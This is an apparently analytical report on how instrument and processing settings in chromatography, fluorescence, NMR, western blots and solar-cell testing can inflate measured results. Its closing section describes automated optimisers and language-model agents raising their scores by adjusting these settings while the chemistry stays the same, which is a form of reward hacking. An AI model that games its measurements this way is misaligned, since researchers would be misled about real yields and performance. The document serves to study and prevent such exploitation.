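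For the real sky, where the true intensities were unknown, the astronomers raised λ for rrlPLS to twenty times its best value in the simulations. They judged the result best partly because its map showed the most intense gas structures. They had some reason to do this, since ordinary asymmetric least squares had weakened the strong sources, arPLS had erased most of the emission, and the artificial lines gave them an independent check. An automated laboratory that chose its baseline by the strength of the resulting signal would be following the same rule, but without known added signals it could not tell when the extra signal was background.

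Gkountanas and colleagues compared automatic baseline correction with ordinary integration in chromatography, using solutions of known concentration. Average recovery at each concentration ranged from 99.3% to 103.4% of the true amount with ordinary integration, and from 85.5% to 107.4% with baseline correction. The lowest figure came from one of the weakest solutions. The range with baseline correction is a fair estimate of the error that remains when sample and calibrant share the same settings.

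A larger test suggests that no single default would solve the problem. *Critical comparison of background correction algorithms used in chromatography* (2022) tested 35 combinations of baseline and noise-removal methods on 500 partly simulated chromatograms with known peak areas. A combination that included arPLS usually gave the smallest errors for signals with relatively little noise, but a method that builds the baseline from local minimum values gave smaller errors in area for noisier signals. An agent can therefore justify changing the method whenever the noise changes, and a reviewer would need to know whether it chose the new method before or after seeing the score.

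### How smoothing works

Smoothing replaces each data point with a weighted average of its neighbours. A moving average gives every point in a window the same weight. A Gaussian filter uses bell-shaped weights, called the kernel, so that nearby points count most. A Savitzky–Golay filter fits a low-degree polynomial to the points in a window and replaces the middle point with the polynomial's value there. Schmid, Rath and Diebold (2022), in *Why and How Savitzky–Golay Filters Should Be Replaced*, say that this filter preserves peak height better than many comparable filters but suppresses rapid noise poorly. They recommend several replacements, one of which minimises the same kind of sum as asymmetric least squares, but with equal weights above and below the curve.

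The Gaussian filter is the easiest to work through. Take a bell-shaped peak with a standard deviation σ of 10 points, in white noise, meaning noise that is independent from one point to the next. The kernel also has a standard deviation s of 10 points. Smoothing spreads the peak to a standard deviation of √(10² + 10²) = 14.1 points without changing its area, so its height has to fall:

height after / height before = σ / √(σ² + s²) = 10 / 14.1 = 0.71

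The noise falls much further, because positive and negative errors cancel in the average. Its standard deviation shrinks by the square root of the sum of the squared weights, the reciprocal of what O'Haver, in *A Pragmatic Introduction to Signal Processing*, calls the noise reduction factor. For a Gaussian kernel:

noise after / noise before = √(1 / (2s√π)) = √(1 / 35.4) = 0.17

The signal-to-noise ratio therefore rises by 0.707 / 0.168, or about 4.2 times. No other Gaussian kernel does better for this peak, because the gain is largest when the kernel is as wide as the peak. Kernels half or twice as wide both give about 3.8. The other filters trade height against noise differently for the same peak:

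| Filter | Height left | Noise left | Gain in signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving average, 5 points | 0.99 | 0.45 | 2.2 |
| Moving average, 29 points | 0.74 | 0.19 | 4.0 |
| Savitzky–Golay, quadratic, 29 points | 0.97 | 0.28 | 3.5 |
| Gaussian, standard deviation 10 points | 0.71 | 0.17 | 4.2 |

Smoothing can also happen before anyone sees the data. Blanc and colleagues describe a bunching factor, which averages several consecutive readings into one. If the instrument stores only the averages, bunching is an acquisition setting, and nobody can recover the original readings.

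### Which scores respond

The gain in signal-to-noise ratio is real for detecting whether a peak is present. A peak only as high as the standard deviation of the noise is practically invisible, but after the Gaussian filter its signal-to-noise ratio is 4.2, above the detection threshold of three that many laboratories use.

Signal-to-noise ratios are not comparable between samples that were filtered differently. Suppose two samples have peaks of the same width, one 10 mAU high and the other 4 mAU, both in noise of 1 mAU. Without smoothing, the stronger sample has a ratio of 10. If the optimiser smooths only the weaker sample, that sample's ratio is 17, although it holds 40% as much product. An optimiser rewarded for signal-to-noise ratio can raise its score this way in software alone, so it may well adjust the filter before it tries to improve the chemistry.

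Smoothing can raise or lower the number of peaks found. It lifts weak peaks over a detection threshold, but it also merges neighbours. Two equal peaks 25 points apart, each with a standard deviation of 10 points, have separate tops before the Gaussian filter is applied and a single top afterwards. *A Simple Micromilled Microfluidic Impedance Cytometer with Vertical Parallel Electrodes* compared moving averages of 5 and 50 points on a device that counts cells by their electrical pulses. It found that the 50-point window flattened the pulses, which makes missed cells more likely.

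Baseline correction also affects peak counts. In *Effect of background correction on peak detection and quantification* (2012), a least-squares method weakened peaks, which lowered the count, while a method based on singular value decomposition added noise that registered as false peaks at low thresholds. Neither method improved quantification by a statistically significant amount. A laboratory that scores a reaction by the number of compounds it detects could therefore record a false discovery produced by the correction method.

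Smoothing usually raises the signal-to-noise ratio but lowers measured image sharpness. One measure of sharpness averages the squared differences between neighbouring pixels, which noise increases. In an image of white noise, a Gaussian filter with a standard deviation of one pixel lowers this score by about 98%. An optimiser set to maximise the score would turn smoothing off, or apply a filter that exaggerates edges, without improving the microscope's focus.

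Smoothing barely changes peak area, because the weights in each of these filters add up to one and the filter only moves signal to neighboring points. If the integration limits stay at three standard deviations of the original peak, the Gaussian filter moves about 3% of the area outside them. Smoothing also does little for the precision of the area, since integration already averages the noise. It does change the area when the software smooths before fitting an asymmetric baseline, because less noise then produces less false area. Filtering only some samples can therefore shift their yields by a few percentage points.

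One way to keep the benefit of smoothing without the distortion is to find peaks on the smoothed trace but measure them on the original. Zhang (2025), in *Projection Profiling*, analysed herbal medicine tablets whose chromatograms contain many peaks. The software ran a moving average over the trace three times to find the peaks, then measured their areas on the unsmoothed trace.

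## Detector gain and exposure time

Gain and exposure time affect the recorded trace itself, unlike baseline correction and smoothing. Exposure time is how long the detector collects light for each reading, and gain is how strongly the instrument amplifies the signal. Many fluorescence instruments use a photomultiplier tube, which turns a detected photon into an electron and multiplies that electron over several stages. The gain setting controls the voltage across those stages.

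An optimiser scored on raw brightness can double its score by doubling the exposure or the amplification. Converting brightness to a concentration removes this advantage, as long as the calibrant is measured at the same settings and the detector stays below its maximum reading.

### Exposure and photon noise

Photons arrive at random moments, so if a detector collects an average of N photons per exposure, the count varies between exposures with a standard deviation of √N. This variation is called photon noise or shot noise. When it is the only noise, the signal-to-noise ratio is N / √N = √N. Measuring brightness to within 1% therefore takes at least 10,000 detected photons, as *Optical constraints on two-photon voltage imaging* points out. An exposure four times as long collects 40,000 photons and reduces the error to 0.5%.

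Real measurements also contain background light and noise from the detector. *Thermal illumination limits in 3D Raman microscopy* combines them in one formula:

SNR = S / √(S + S_b + N_d²)

S is the number of signal photons, S_b the number of background photons and N_d the detector noise. S and S_b both grow in proportion to exposure time. If N_d comes mainly from reading out the detector, it stays the same regardless of exposure time, so a longer exposure improves the signal-to-noise ratio of weak samples more than the square-root rule suggests. With 25 signal photons, no background and a detector noise of 20, the ratio is 1.2. Quadrupling the exposure raises it to 4.5, almost in proportion to time.

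Gain amplifies the signal, the background light and the photon noise of both, so it can't improve the signal relative to the other two. It helps only against noise that the electronics add after the amplification. An optimiser rewarded for signal-to-noise ratio would therefore favour long exposures, which collect more photons. These would make the measurement more precise, but they would also raise the score even if the vial held no more product.

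### The same well at four gains

A plate reader measures the light from each well of a plastic plate, usually in arbitrary units that depend on the gain. González-Cebrián, Borràs-Ferrís and colleagues (2023), in *PLATERO*, filled wells with known concentrations of fluorescein, a green fluorescent dye, and read each well eight times at gain settings of 50, 60, 70 and 80. They fitted this model to the readings:

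F_observed = F_real · exp(b₁G + b₂G²)

G is the gain setting, F_observed is the reading, and F_real is the light from the well on a scale that doesn't depend on gain. The fit gave b₁ = 0.24298 and b₂ = −9.933 × 10⁻⁴. (The paper's table of coefficients has −0.0933 × 10⁻³ for b₂, apparently a misprint, since that value would put some readings in the millions.)

Raising the setting from 50 to 80 adds 0.24298 × 30 = 7.29 to the exponent through the first term and subtracts 9.933 × 10⁻⁴ × (80² − 50²) = 3.87 through the second. The exponent rises by 3.42, so the reading rises about 30-fold. The table shows the model's predictions for a well with 0.078 µM fluorescein, along with measured readings for blanks, which contained only buffer.

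| Gain setting | Amplification relative to setting 50 | Blank reading | Calculated reading at 0.078 µM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 4 | 1,185 |
| 60 | 3.8 | 10 | 4,508 |
| 70 | 11.9 | 26 | 14,069 |
| 80 | 30.4 | 65 | 36,010 |

The blank rose only 16-fold, but it should have risen 30-fold too if gain multiplied everything in the reading. All four blanks can be reproduced to within one count by assuming a fixed offset of about 2 counts, added after amplification, plus about 2 counts of background that grow with the gain. Whatever the cause, dividing by the blank does not cancel the gain, so a score defined as signal over blank would rise from about 300 at setting 50 to about 550 at setting 80 with the same dye in the same well.

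### From counts to concentration

González-Cebrián and colleagues reverse the effect of gain with a single formula:

C = c₀ + c₁ · (F_observed − F_blank) · exp(−b₁G − b₂G²)

Subtracting the blank for setting 80 from the reading of 36,010 at that setting leaves 35,945 counts. Dividing by the setting's gain factor, about 479,900, gives 0.0749. The straight line fitted to the known solutions (c₀ = −0.0011, c₁ = 1.0576) converts this to 0.078 µM. The reading of 1,185 at setting 50 gives the same concentration. But if an agent took the reading at setting 80 and the software applied the blank and gain factor for setting 50, the result would be 2.4 µM, 31 times too high.

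The team fitted the model to 11 of the 16 wells at each of three concentrations and tested it on the other five. The largest error was 5.6%. The 95% confidence intervals, about 4.4% either side of each estimate, contained the known concentration in 95.3% of cases. For two wells, the intervals missed it more often than they should have. The raw readings from those wells were off at all four gains, so the likely cause is pipetting, not the model. The team's reported variances for these concentrations imply that the correction reduced the effect of changing the gain from 30-fold to a scatter of 1.2% to 1.3%, slightly less than the 1.4% to 1.6% between wells meant to be identical.

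Dividing the reading by the gain setting, a common shortcut, works far worse. Between settings 50 and 80, it corrects for a factor of 1.6 and leaves a factor of 19 uncorrected. Its errors ranged from 9% to 82%.

The coefficients are valid only for the reader that produced them, and only over a limited range. The team also tested the model on two stronger solutions, which it had left out of the fit because they saturated the detector at the two highest gains. The model's estimates for these solutions were too low on average.

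A laboratory doesn't need a gain model if it reads samples and calibrants at the same gain. In the GPT-5 experiment on protein synthesis, Smith and colleagues list the wavelengths and the number of flashes for the final reading but no gain. The omission matters little, because a higher gain would have raised the readings of the protein standards on each plate along with those of the samples. For reactions in larger vessels, they adjusted the dilution to the expected amount of protein so that the brightness stayed within the range of the standards. This avoids changing the gain but adds a dilution factor to the calculation, and an error in that factor changes the result just as directly.

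### The same bacteria in 72 laboratories

*Quantification of bacterial fluorescence using independent calibrants* (Beal, Haddock-Angelli and colleagues, 2018) reports a large test of calibration for this kind of measurement. Teams at 92 institutions started the study, and 72 of the institutions supplied data. Each team received the same pieces of DNA to put into *E. coli* bacteria. Three make the bacteria produce green fluorescent protein at a strong, medium or weak level. There was also a positive control, which glows, and a negative control, which doesn't. The teams received a fluorescein-type dye to calibrate brightness and a silica suspension to calibrate the cloudiness of the culture, which indicates how many cells it holds. Most teams used plate readers, and some used flow cytometers, which measure cells one by one.

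For the plate readers and similar instruments, the factor that converts raw brightness into dye concentration varied 1,850-fold between laboratories, even after excluding the highest and lowest tenth of the values. For flow cytometers it varied only 10.7-fold, which Beal and colleagues attribute to the protocol's instructions for adjusting the measurement range.

They expressed the disagreement between laboratories as a geometric standard deviation. A value of 2 means about two-thirds of results lie between half and twice the typical result. The last column of the table gives the ratio of the top to the bottom of the range that would hold about 95% of results.

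| Treatment of the 65 plate-reader data sets | Geometric standard deviation | Width of the 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary units | about 20 | about 160,000-fold |
| Divided by the positive control | 3.2 | about 105-fold |
| Calibrated and filtered | 2.1 | about 19-fold |
| Calibrated, filtered and divided by the positive control | 1.7 | about 8-fold |

Calibration alone did not reduce the spread, because a few data sets were far off. It did put all the controls on one scale, so the team could recognise implausible ones. They discarded a data set if its positive control was more than threefold above or below the median, or if its negative control was bright or clearly below zero. This left 30 of the 65 sets.

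Beal and colleagues argue that this filter is fair because it does not use data from the three test constructs. The filter does not use them, but it still accounts for part of the improvement, because a calibration mistake shifts the controls and the test constructs together. Removing laboratories with unusual controls is therefore bound to bring the remaining results closer to each other. The figures of 2.1 and 1.7 show what laboratories achieve when their controls pass the filter, which happened less than half the time.

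The laboratories' values agreed with each other but were not accurate. *Comparative analysis of three studies measuring fluorescence from engineered bacterial genetic constructs* (Beal, Baldwin and colleagues, 2021) compared the study with two later rounds and found its plate-reader values about 29 times too high. At face value, the strongest construct produced 3.9 million fluorescent proteins per cell, but an *E. coli* cell contains only 3 to 4 million proteins in total. The organisers had prepared the calibration dye in a single batch, so an error in it would have shifted every laboratory's results in the same direction. Leftover tubes of that dye differed about sevenfold from the later batches, which leaves a roughly fourfold gap without a firm explanation. Comparisons within the first study still hold. An optimiser that switched from a sound batch of dye to a faulty one like this could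 record a large improvement with the same bacteria.

Calibration also reduces the differences between readings from different machines, but doesn't eliminate them. De Wannemaeker, Mey and colleagues (2023), in *Standardization of Fluorescent Reporter Assays in Synthetic Biology*, read the same plates of bacteria on four plate readers, whose raw readings differed by up to 375-fold. After calibration, the results were within the same order of magnitude, and the two oldest machines still deviated the most.

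### When the detector runs out of range

All these corrections assume that twice the light gives twice the reading, which fails at saturation. A detector that stores each reading as a 16-bit number records any signal above 65,535 counts as 65,535.

Suppose the score is the brightness of a product divided by that of a reference. At the original exposure, the product gives 20,000 counts and the reference gives 40,000, so the score is 0.50.

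| Exposure | Product | Reference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20,000 | 40,000 | 0.50 |
| 1.6 times | 32,000 | 64,000 | 0.50 |
| 2 times | 40,000 | 65,535 | 0.61 |
| 3 times | 60,000 | 65,535 | 0.92 |
| 4 times | 65,535 | 65,535 | 1.00 |

At triple the exposure, the reference should read 120,000 but clips at 65,535. The product is still within range, so the ratio becomes 0.92. If an optimiser varied the exposure, the ratio would stay constant up to 1.64 times the original exposure, then rise steadily until the product also clipped. With enough exposure, the ratio can reach 1.00 for any product weaker than its reference, so the weakest samples can be inflated the most. For a product with 1% of the reference's brightness, the ratio could rise 100-fold.

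The effect is smaller if the score uses peak areas, because only the top of a peak clips. For two bell-shaped peaks with the heights in this example, clipping at triple exposure removes a quarter of the reference peak's area, which raises the ratio of areas to 0.67.

The same error occurs in western blots, which separate proteins on a gel and make selected ones visible as bands. Researchers usually divide the intensity of the band of interest by that of a common protein such as tubulin, to correct for differences in how much sample they loaded. *Quantifying western blots* (Bell, 2016) describes a comparison between normal and mutant cells in which researchers accidentally loaded more of the normal sample. The film was saturated, so the two tubulin bands looked equally strong and the correction did nothing. The protein of interest seemed scarcer in the mutant, although its level was the same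 in both. In another of Bell's examples, researchers lengthened the exposure to make two faint bands clearer and overexposed two strong ones. The reference band is often the first to saturate because, as *Brief guide to western blot assays* notes, common control proteins tend to give strong signals.

Saturation can also raise a score that has no reference. *AxoDen*, which describes software for measuring how densely nerve fibres fill a brain region, shows an overexposed image in which too many pixels had reached the maximum value of 255, so the software overestimated the signal.

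Most modern detection software can show when a signal is saturated, according to *Guidelines for authors and reviewers on antibody use in physiology studies*. But a warning at the maximum reading may come too late. De Wannemaeker and colleagues fitted a straight line to a series of dye dilutions and checked how far each point lay from it. On two of their four plate readers, readings stopped rising in proportion to the dye before the detector saturated. An agent could keep every reading below the maximum of 65,535 and still compress the strong signals relative to the weak ones.

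### Measurements that change the sample

The light that reaches a sample during an exposure can alter the material. In photobleaching, light permanently destroys a dye's ability to fluoresce. Stronger illumination speeds this up and can also harm living cells, according to *Noise Sources and Strategies for Signal Quality Improvement in Biological Imaging*. Electron and X-ray beams can damage a material directly.

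How much the light bleaches the dye depends on the instrument. González-Cebrián and colleagues cite an experiment in which fluorescein lost 6.6% of its brightness during ten minutes under a 100-watt lamp. Most plate readers use a flash lamp of at most 20 watts and light a sample for about 20 milliseconds per reading, so one reading causes little bleaching. Repeated readings may cause more. When the team left the dye solutions unmixed between readings on a second plate reader, the variance between repeats was 1.6 to 2.6 times as high as in a run that followed the normal procedure, and they name bleaching as the possible cause.

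Bleaching makes it hard to separate the acquisition settings a from the sample conditions x. Suppose a long exposure destroys 20% of the reference dye's fluorescence but only 5% of the product's. The ratio from the earlier example rises from 0.50 to 0.59, although the amount of product is the same. Because the dyes have changed, an auditor who reads the sample again at the laboratory's usual exposure will also get 0.59.

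## Settings that distort ratios and calibrated yields

Dividing a product's signal by a reference signal usually protects a score against changes in the instrument. If a fluorescence lamp becomes 20% brighter, both signals rise by 20% and the ratio stays the same. But the ratio changes when a setting affects the two signals differently, as when overexposing a western blot clips the reference band.

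Write n_P and n_R for the amounts of product and reference, and g_P(a) and g_R(a) for the signal each gives per unit amount at acquisition settings a:

signal ratio = g_P(a) · n_P / (g_R(a) · n_R)

If a laboratory calibrates this ratio at settings a₀ and then measures at settings a, its result is off by the factor

[g_P(a) / g_R(a)] / [g_P(a₀) / g_R(a₀)]

A setting's effect cancels only when this factor is 1. The detection wavelength in chromatography, the time between pulses in NMR and the voltage scan of a solar cell can each move the factor far from 1 while every reading stays within the detector's range.

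### Detection wavelength

The ultraviolet detector in a chromatograph responds to the amount of a substance and to its absorptivity, which is how strongly a given amount absorbs at the chosen wavelength. Area percent therefore weights each substance by its absorptivity. For a mixture of product and starting material, with f for the product's true molar fraction and r for its absorptivity divided by that of the starting material:

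area percent = 100% × r · f / (r · f + 1 − f)

An equimolar mixture of the product and one other compound measures as 50% product at a wavelength where both absorb equally. At a wavelength where the product absorbs four times as strongly, the same mixture measures as 4 / (4 + 1) = 80%. The error is largest, at 33 percentage points, when a third of the mixture is product, and falls to 7 points when 90% is product. An optimiser would therefore gain most from choosing the second wavelength when its yields were modest.

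Chemists correct for this with response factors, the signal per unit amount of each substance relative to a chosen standard. Dividing each area by its response factor turns 80 and 20 back into 20 and 20, or 50%. Slides by the contract laboratory Jordi Labs (2019) give factors per unit mass for three related antioxidants: 1.00 for Irganox 1035, 1.08 for Irganox 1010 and 0.58 for Irganox 1076. These factors roughly follow the number of light-absorbing groups per unit mass. An Irganox 1010 molecule has four such groups and an Irganox 1076 molecule has one, so uncorrected peak areas for an equimolar mixture of the two would give about 80% Irganox 1010, much like the invented example.

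Changing the wavelength would have little effect on that figure, because the light-absorbing groups are equivalent and their response factors stay nearly constant. Jordi Labs notes that the factors do vary with wavelength when the groups differ. This is common when a reaction builds or breaks a light-absorbing part of the molecule, and a response factor measured at 254 nm may then be badly wrong at 280 nm. Many chromatographs store full spectra throughout the run, so an auditor can recalculate the results at another wavelength. If the detector records only one wavelength, the laboratory has to inject the sample again.

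Measuring a response factor normally requires a pure sample of known amount, which a laboratory exploring new reactions may not have. *Newly designed liquid chromatographic method using relative molar sensitivity* avoids part of this problem by using NMR to find the concentrations of solutions of six related plant compounds, then measuring how strongly each compound responds in the chromatograph relative to one of them. Later analyses need only that one compound as a standard. NMR can measure these concentrations because the area of a signal depends on the number of hydrogen atoms producing it, whatever molecule they belong to, provided the spectrometer gives all of them time to recover between pulses.

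### Repetition time in NMR

In a strong magnet, the hydrogen nuclei in a sample build up a small net magnetisation along the field. A radio pulse tips this magnetisation sideways, where a coil can detect it, and it then grows back along the field with a time constant called T1. Spectrometers repeat the pulse and add up the results to reduce noise. A 90° pulse tips all the available magnetisation, so the signal from each repeat depends on how much has grown back since the last one:

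signal = full signal × [1 − exp(−TR / T1)]

The repetition time (TR) is the time from one pulse to the next. Its effect cancels in a ratio if the product and the internal standard have the same T1, but they often don't. If T1 is 1 second for the product and 5 seconds for the standard, a TR of 2 seconds gives 86% of the product's full signal but only 33% of the standard's. This inflates the ratio by a factor of 2.6, so a true yield of 30% appears as 79%.

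| TR (s) | Product signal | Standard signal | Reported yield (true yield 30%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 18% | 105% |
| 2 | 86% | 33% | 79% |
| 5 | 99% | 63% | 47% |
| 10 | 100% | 86% | 35% |
| 25 | 100% | 99% | 30% |

As TR gets shorter, the inflation approaches the ratio of the two T1 values, which is five here. Most chemists would question a yield of 105%, but an inflated yield of 79% looks like a good result. If the standard recovered faster than the product, a short TR would lower the score instead.

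An agent could shorten TR for an innocent reason, such as saving time. Sixteen repeats take 6 minutes 40 seconds at a TR of 25 seconds, but 32 seconds at a TR of 2 seconds. An optimiser rewarded for both throughput and yield would score higher on both.

The usual rule, as in guidance from the University of Oxford, is to wait at least five times the T1 of the slowest signal, which recovers 99.3% of the signal after a 90° pulse. *Degree of Quantitation (Q) and Accuracy in qNMR*, from the US drug-standards organisation USP, recommends at least ten times T1 for ideal results. The software company Mestrelab recommends seven times T1 for high-precision work, five for conventional quantitative NMR and one for routine spectra used only to count hydrogens. At one T1, a signal recovers only 63% of its full size, so an agent that reuses a routine setting for a yield measurement can unintentionally cause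 a large error.

Fixing the delay between pulses doesn't fully solve this. T1 varies with concentration, purity, temperature and solvent, as USP points out, so a delay that was long enough in one solvent may be too short in the next. The pulse angle matters as well. University of Colorado's *Quantitation in NMR* defines TR as the recording time plus the delay, and relates the signal to the pulse angle α. In its usual form, the relation is:

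fraction of full signal = (1 − E) / (1 − E · cos α), with E = exp(−TR / T1)

In the example above, a 30° pulse at a TR of 2 seconds gives a reported yield of 37%. Changing only the pulse angle to 90° raises it to 79%. An auditor needs both T1 values to detect the error by reprocessing the raw data. Without them, the auditor can detect it by measuring the tube again with a long delay, because ordinary NMR leaves the sample unchanged.

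### Phase, baseline and integration range in NMR

Quantitative NMR is also sensitive to processing settings, partly because its peaks have long tails. *Purity Assessment of Aryltetralin Lactone Lignans by Quantitative 1H Nuclear Magnetic Resonance* states that an integration range has to span 64 times the peak's width at half height to cover more than 99% of the area. This follows from the ideal shape of an NMR peak, a Lorentzian, for which 25 widths cover 97.5% of the area and 5 widths cover 87%. The loss cancels if the product and the standard are integrated over the same multiple of their own widths, but integrating the product over 64 widths and the standard over 5 would inflate the yield by 13%.

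As in chromatography, a wide range also takes in more of any baseline offset, and it may include neighbouring peaks. Over 64 widths, an offset of 0.1% of the peak's height adds about 4% to the area. Roughly 1.1% of carbon atoms are the heavier isotope carbon-13, which splits the signal of an attached hydrogen into two small side peaks called satellites. Texas A&M University (2024) warns that leaving them out can reduce accuracy by up to 1.1%, and advises doing less to the data when in doubt.

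Phase correction makes peaks symmetrical. A wrong phase mixes in a second shape that is positive on one side of the peak and negative on the other. For an ideal peak, a phase error of 5° changes the area by 0.4% if the integration range is symmetrical. If the range extends 5 peak widths to one side and 15 to the other, the area changes by about 3%, up or down depending on the sign of the error.

These errors can be small when analysts work carefully. *Two Ways to Achieve the Same Goal*, which validated an NMR method for a compound in plant extracts, compared three analysts, three baseline algorithms and a threefold range of line broadening, a form of smoothing. It found no significant differences, although it cites reports that processing by different analysts is among the largest sources of error. None of its analysts had a reason to prefer a high result. The lignan study integrated each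 signal six times and averaged the values to reduce random error. Keeping only the highest value would overstate the area by about 1.3 standard deviations on average.

### One solar cell, several efficiencies

Voltage scans can distort a score far more. A solar cell's efficiency is its maximum electrical power output divided by the power of the light falling on it. To find that maximum, an instrument records the current while sweeping the voltage across the illuminated cell between short circuit, where the voltage is zero, and open circuit, where the current is zero. Laboratories often calibrate the lamp with a silicon cell, whose current settles in well under a millisecond, so the speed of the sweep hardly affects the reference.

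Perovskite cells, which absorb light in a crystalline layer usually containing lead and a halogen such as iodine, respond much more slowly. The prevailing explanation is that ions (charged atoms) drift through the layer when the voltage changes and collect near the contacts, where they help or hinder the extraction of current. The current at a given voltage therefore depends on earlier voltages, an effect called hysteresis. A reverse scan, which starts at or above the open-circuit voltage and runs down to zero, usually gives a higher efficiency than a forward scan, which runs up from zero.

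Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2015), in *Charge selective contacts, mobile ions and anomalous hysteresis*, measured four perovskite cell designs by scanning the voltage in both directions at 0.38 volts per second. Before scanning, they preconditioned each cell by holding it at 1.4 volts under light for five seconds. They then measured the stabilised efficiency by holding the cells at a constant voltage near the point of maximum power until the current settled. Two of the designs lacked the compact layer of titanium dioxide that normally collects electrons. The table shows the best cell of each design.

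| Design | Reverse scan | Forward scan | Stabilised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, no compact layer | 11.5% | 6.4% | 0% |
| Porous scaffold, no compact layer | 13.2% | 6.5% | 2.7% |
| Flat, with compact layer | 14.2% | 9.5% | 9.1% |
| Porous scaffold, with compact layer | 15.5% | 10.6% | 13.5% |

Reversing the scan direction doubled the second cell's measured efficiency, from 6.5% to 13.2%. Averaging the two directions would still have overstated its performance, giving 9.9% when the cell could sustain only 2.7%. The first cell averaged 9.0% but delivered no measurable steady power. Scanning all four cells in the same direction at least ranks the best design first. An optimiser free to choose the direction for each cell could report 13.2% for the second and 10.6% for the fourth, and so rank a design that barely works above the best one.

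Preconditioning and scan speed matter as much as direction. In *How reliable are efficiency measurements of perovskite solar cells?*, Dunbar, Duck and colleagues (2017) sent two perovskite cells and a silicon cell to two accredited test laboratories and eight research laboratories. Across the research laboratories, the standard deviation of the reported efficiency was just under 4% for silicon (excluding one laboratory with faulty wiring), just under 5% for the faster perovskite cell, and 35% to 37% for the slower one.

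The team then repeated the laboratories' methods on the slow cell in one laboratory, with the same operator, equipment and light. The highest efficiency was more than twice the lowest. The highest came from holding the cell at open circuit under light for ten minutes and then scanning quickly, and the lowest from holding it at short circuit first. Dunbar and colleagues estimate that a temperature difference would have to be hundreds of degrees to produce the same gap. The cells dated from 2016 and had an unusual design with carbon electrodes, and many later perovskite cells respond faster, so the effect won't be this large in every device.

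Checking that the two scan directions agree can give false assurance. The method that gave the highest efficiency also showed little hysteresis, because the fast scans ended before the ions had moved far. Nemnes, Besleaga and colleagues (2018), in *How measurement protocols influence the dynamic J-V characteristics of perovskite solar cells*, measured hysteresis as the area between the forward and reverse curves divided by the sum of the areas under them. After 30 seconds at 1.3 volts, this index was 12.6% for a scan at 20 millivolts per second and 2.2% at 500 millivolts per second. A fresh cell that had settled at open circuit gave 1.3% when scanned at 5 millivolts per second. The fastest scan therefore showed almost as little hysteresis as the slowest, though their simulations put its curve far from the steady state.

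A fixed voltage range can also precondition a cell by accident. In the same experiments, the open-circuit voltage fell from 1.1 to about 0.98 volts as the cells temporarily degraded. The laboratory kept the same protocol, so a scan that had ended exactly at open circuit now went beyond it and polarised the cells further.

### Stabilised power and its limits

As an early remedy, *Anomalous hysteresis in perovskite solar cells* proposed reporting the stabilised power output alongside the efficiency from the scan. *Best practices in perovskite solar cell efficiency measurements* (Christians, Manser and Kamat, 2015) has the subtitle "Avoiding the error of making bad cells look good". Researchers can measure stabilised output by holding the voltage constant, as Zhang and colleagues did, or by maximum power point tracking, in which software keeps adjusting the voltage to find the highest power.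 *Towards unification of perovskite stability and photovoltaic performance assessment* (2020) describes maximum power point tracking as the ideal approach.

Stopping a measurement too early can inflate the result. A poor choice of voltage can't inflate a truly steady result, because no voltage yields more steady power than the best one. If the output of Zhang's second cell had fallen from 13.2% towards 2.7% with a time constant of 20 seconds, an agent that took its reading after 10 seconds would have recorded 9.1%. The laboratory therefore needs a rule for when the current counts as stable. For their most reliable method, Dunbar and colleagues held each voltage until the current changed by less than 0.2% per minute, judged over four minutes. The two scan directions then agreed to within 1% near maximum power, but measuring both took more than three hours.

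Some cells degrade before they settle, so no method gives an accurate steady value for them. Dunbar and colleagues suggest comparing how long a cell takes to stabilise with how long it takes to degrade. If a cell stabilises in 20 seconds and takes 80 seconds to degrade by 1%, a laboratory can measure several voltages. If both take 20 seconds, it can reliably measure perhaps one, and has to guess the right voltage in advance.

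Preconditioning is a borderline case of inflation because it changes the device. Holding a cell at 1.4 volts moves its ions, and for a few seconds the cell actually converts more light into electricity. One could count the treatment among the sample conditions x, and for some technologies it belongs there. Dunbar and colleagues note that commercial thin-film modules need long exposure to light before testing, to bring them to the state they will reach outdoors. The five-second hold instead puts the cell into a state that fades in use. If V(x) is the power a cell can sustain, the extra efficiency from the hold is inflation, but a laboratory that never specified whether it meant sustained or momentary power could not tell whether its result was inflated.

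## How automated optimisers come to exploit the settings

An optimiser with access to the settings and a rule to keep whatever raises the score can end up trimming a peak so that it passes a quality check. An analyst who does the same knows which result the laboratory wants, but the optimiser doesn't need that information.

### The cheapest route to a higher score

One can write the score as the true value plus an error B that depends on the settings:

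J(x, a, q) = V(x) + B(x, a, q)

The optimiser sees only J, so the search drifts towards whichever of V and B is easier to raise.

That is usually B. Suppose each synthesis takes four hours, including measurement, and one in five improves the yield by two points. Changing the chemistry then gains an average of two points per 20 hours of robot time. Switching off baseline subtraction for the sample alone, as in the earlier chromatography example, gains 6.4 points in about a second of computing. Changing acquisition settings falls in between, since a new reading typically takes minutes and may use up a little of the sample.

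In *OPERA* (Xu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), AI agents ran simulated optical experiments on a fixed budget. Recording a camera frame or projecting a pattern used some of the budget, while reconstructing or analysing recorded data used none. This is realistic for most laboratories, but it also means that an agent that has exhausted its budget can keep reanalysing its data.

Gains from processing settings are also easier to confirm. Repeating a synthesis gives a slightly different yield each time, so an optimiser needs several runs to tell a two-point improvement from noise. Reanalysing a stored trace with the same settings returns the same number, so one trial is enough to confirm a gain. The gain also carries over to other samples, whereas a reagent that helps at 60 °C may do nothing at 80 °C.

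Bayesian optimisation favours options with uncertain results, so it tries unexplored instrument settings as routinely as unexplored temperatures. A language-model agent may not need trial and error, because it can read what each setting does in the software's manual.

The damage is worst when B depends on x, because the ranking can then change, as it did with the solar cells. In the earlier NMR example, a repetition time of 2 seconds turned a true yield of 30% into a reported 79%, because the product recovered faster than the internal standard. A second reaction with a true yield of 60%, whose product recovers at the same rate as the standard, would be reported as 60% at any repetition time. The optimiser picks this second reaction if a long repetition time is fixed in advance, but if it can shorten the time, it picks the first, which makes half as much product.

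Microscopists already let optimisers choose instrument settings, for good reasons. *Building heterogeneous multistep workflows in automated microscopy* (2026) describes a controller that decides whether to take an image or a spectrum next, and chooses the imaging settings. It is guided by a reward computed after each measurement and does not use the full reference data to make its decisions.

In *Towards Self-Optimizing Electron Microscope* (2026), software adjusts the microscope's lens corrector using two scores as rewards. The first is contrast, the standard deviation of the pixel brightness divided by its mean. The second measures how strongly the regular pattern of atoms appears in the image's frequency spectrum. The two scores are highest at different lens settings, so an optimiser given only one would settle on a different image than an optimiser given only the other.

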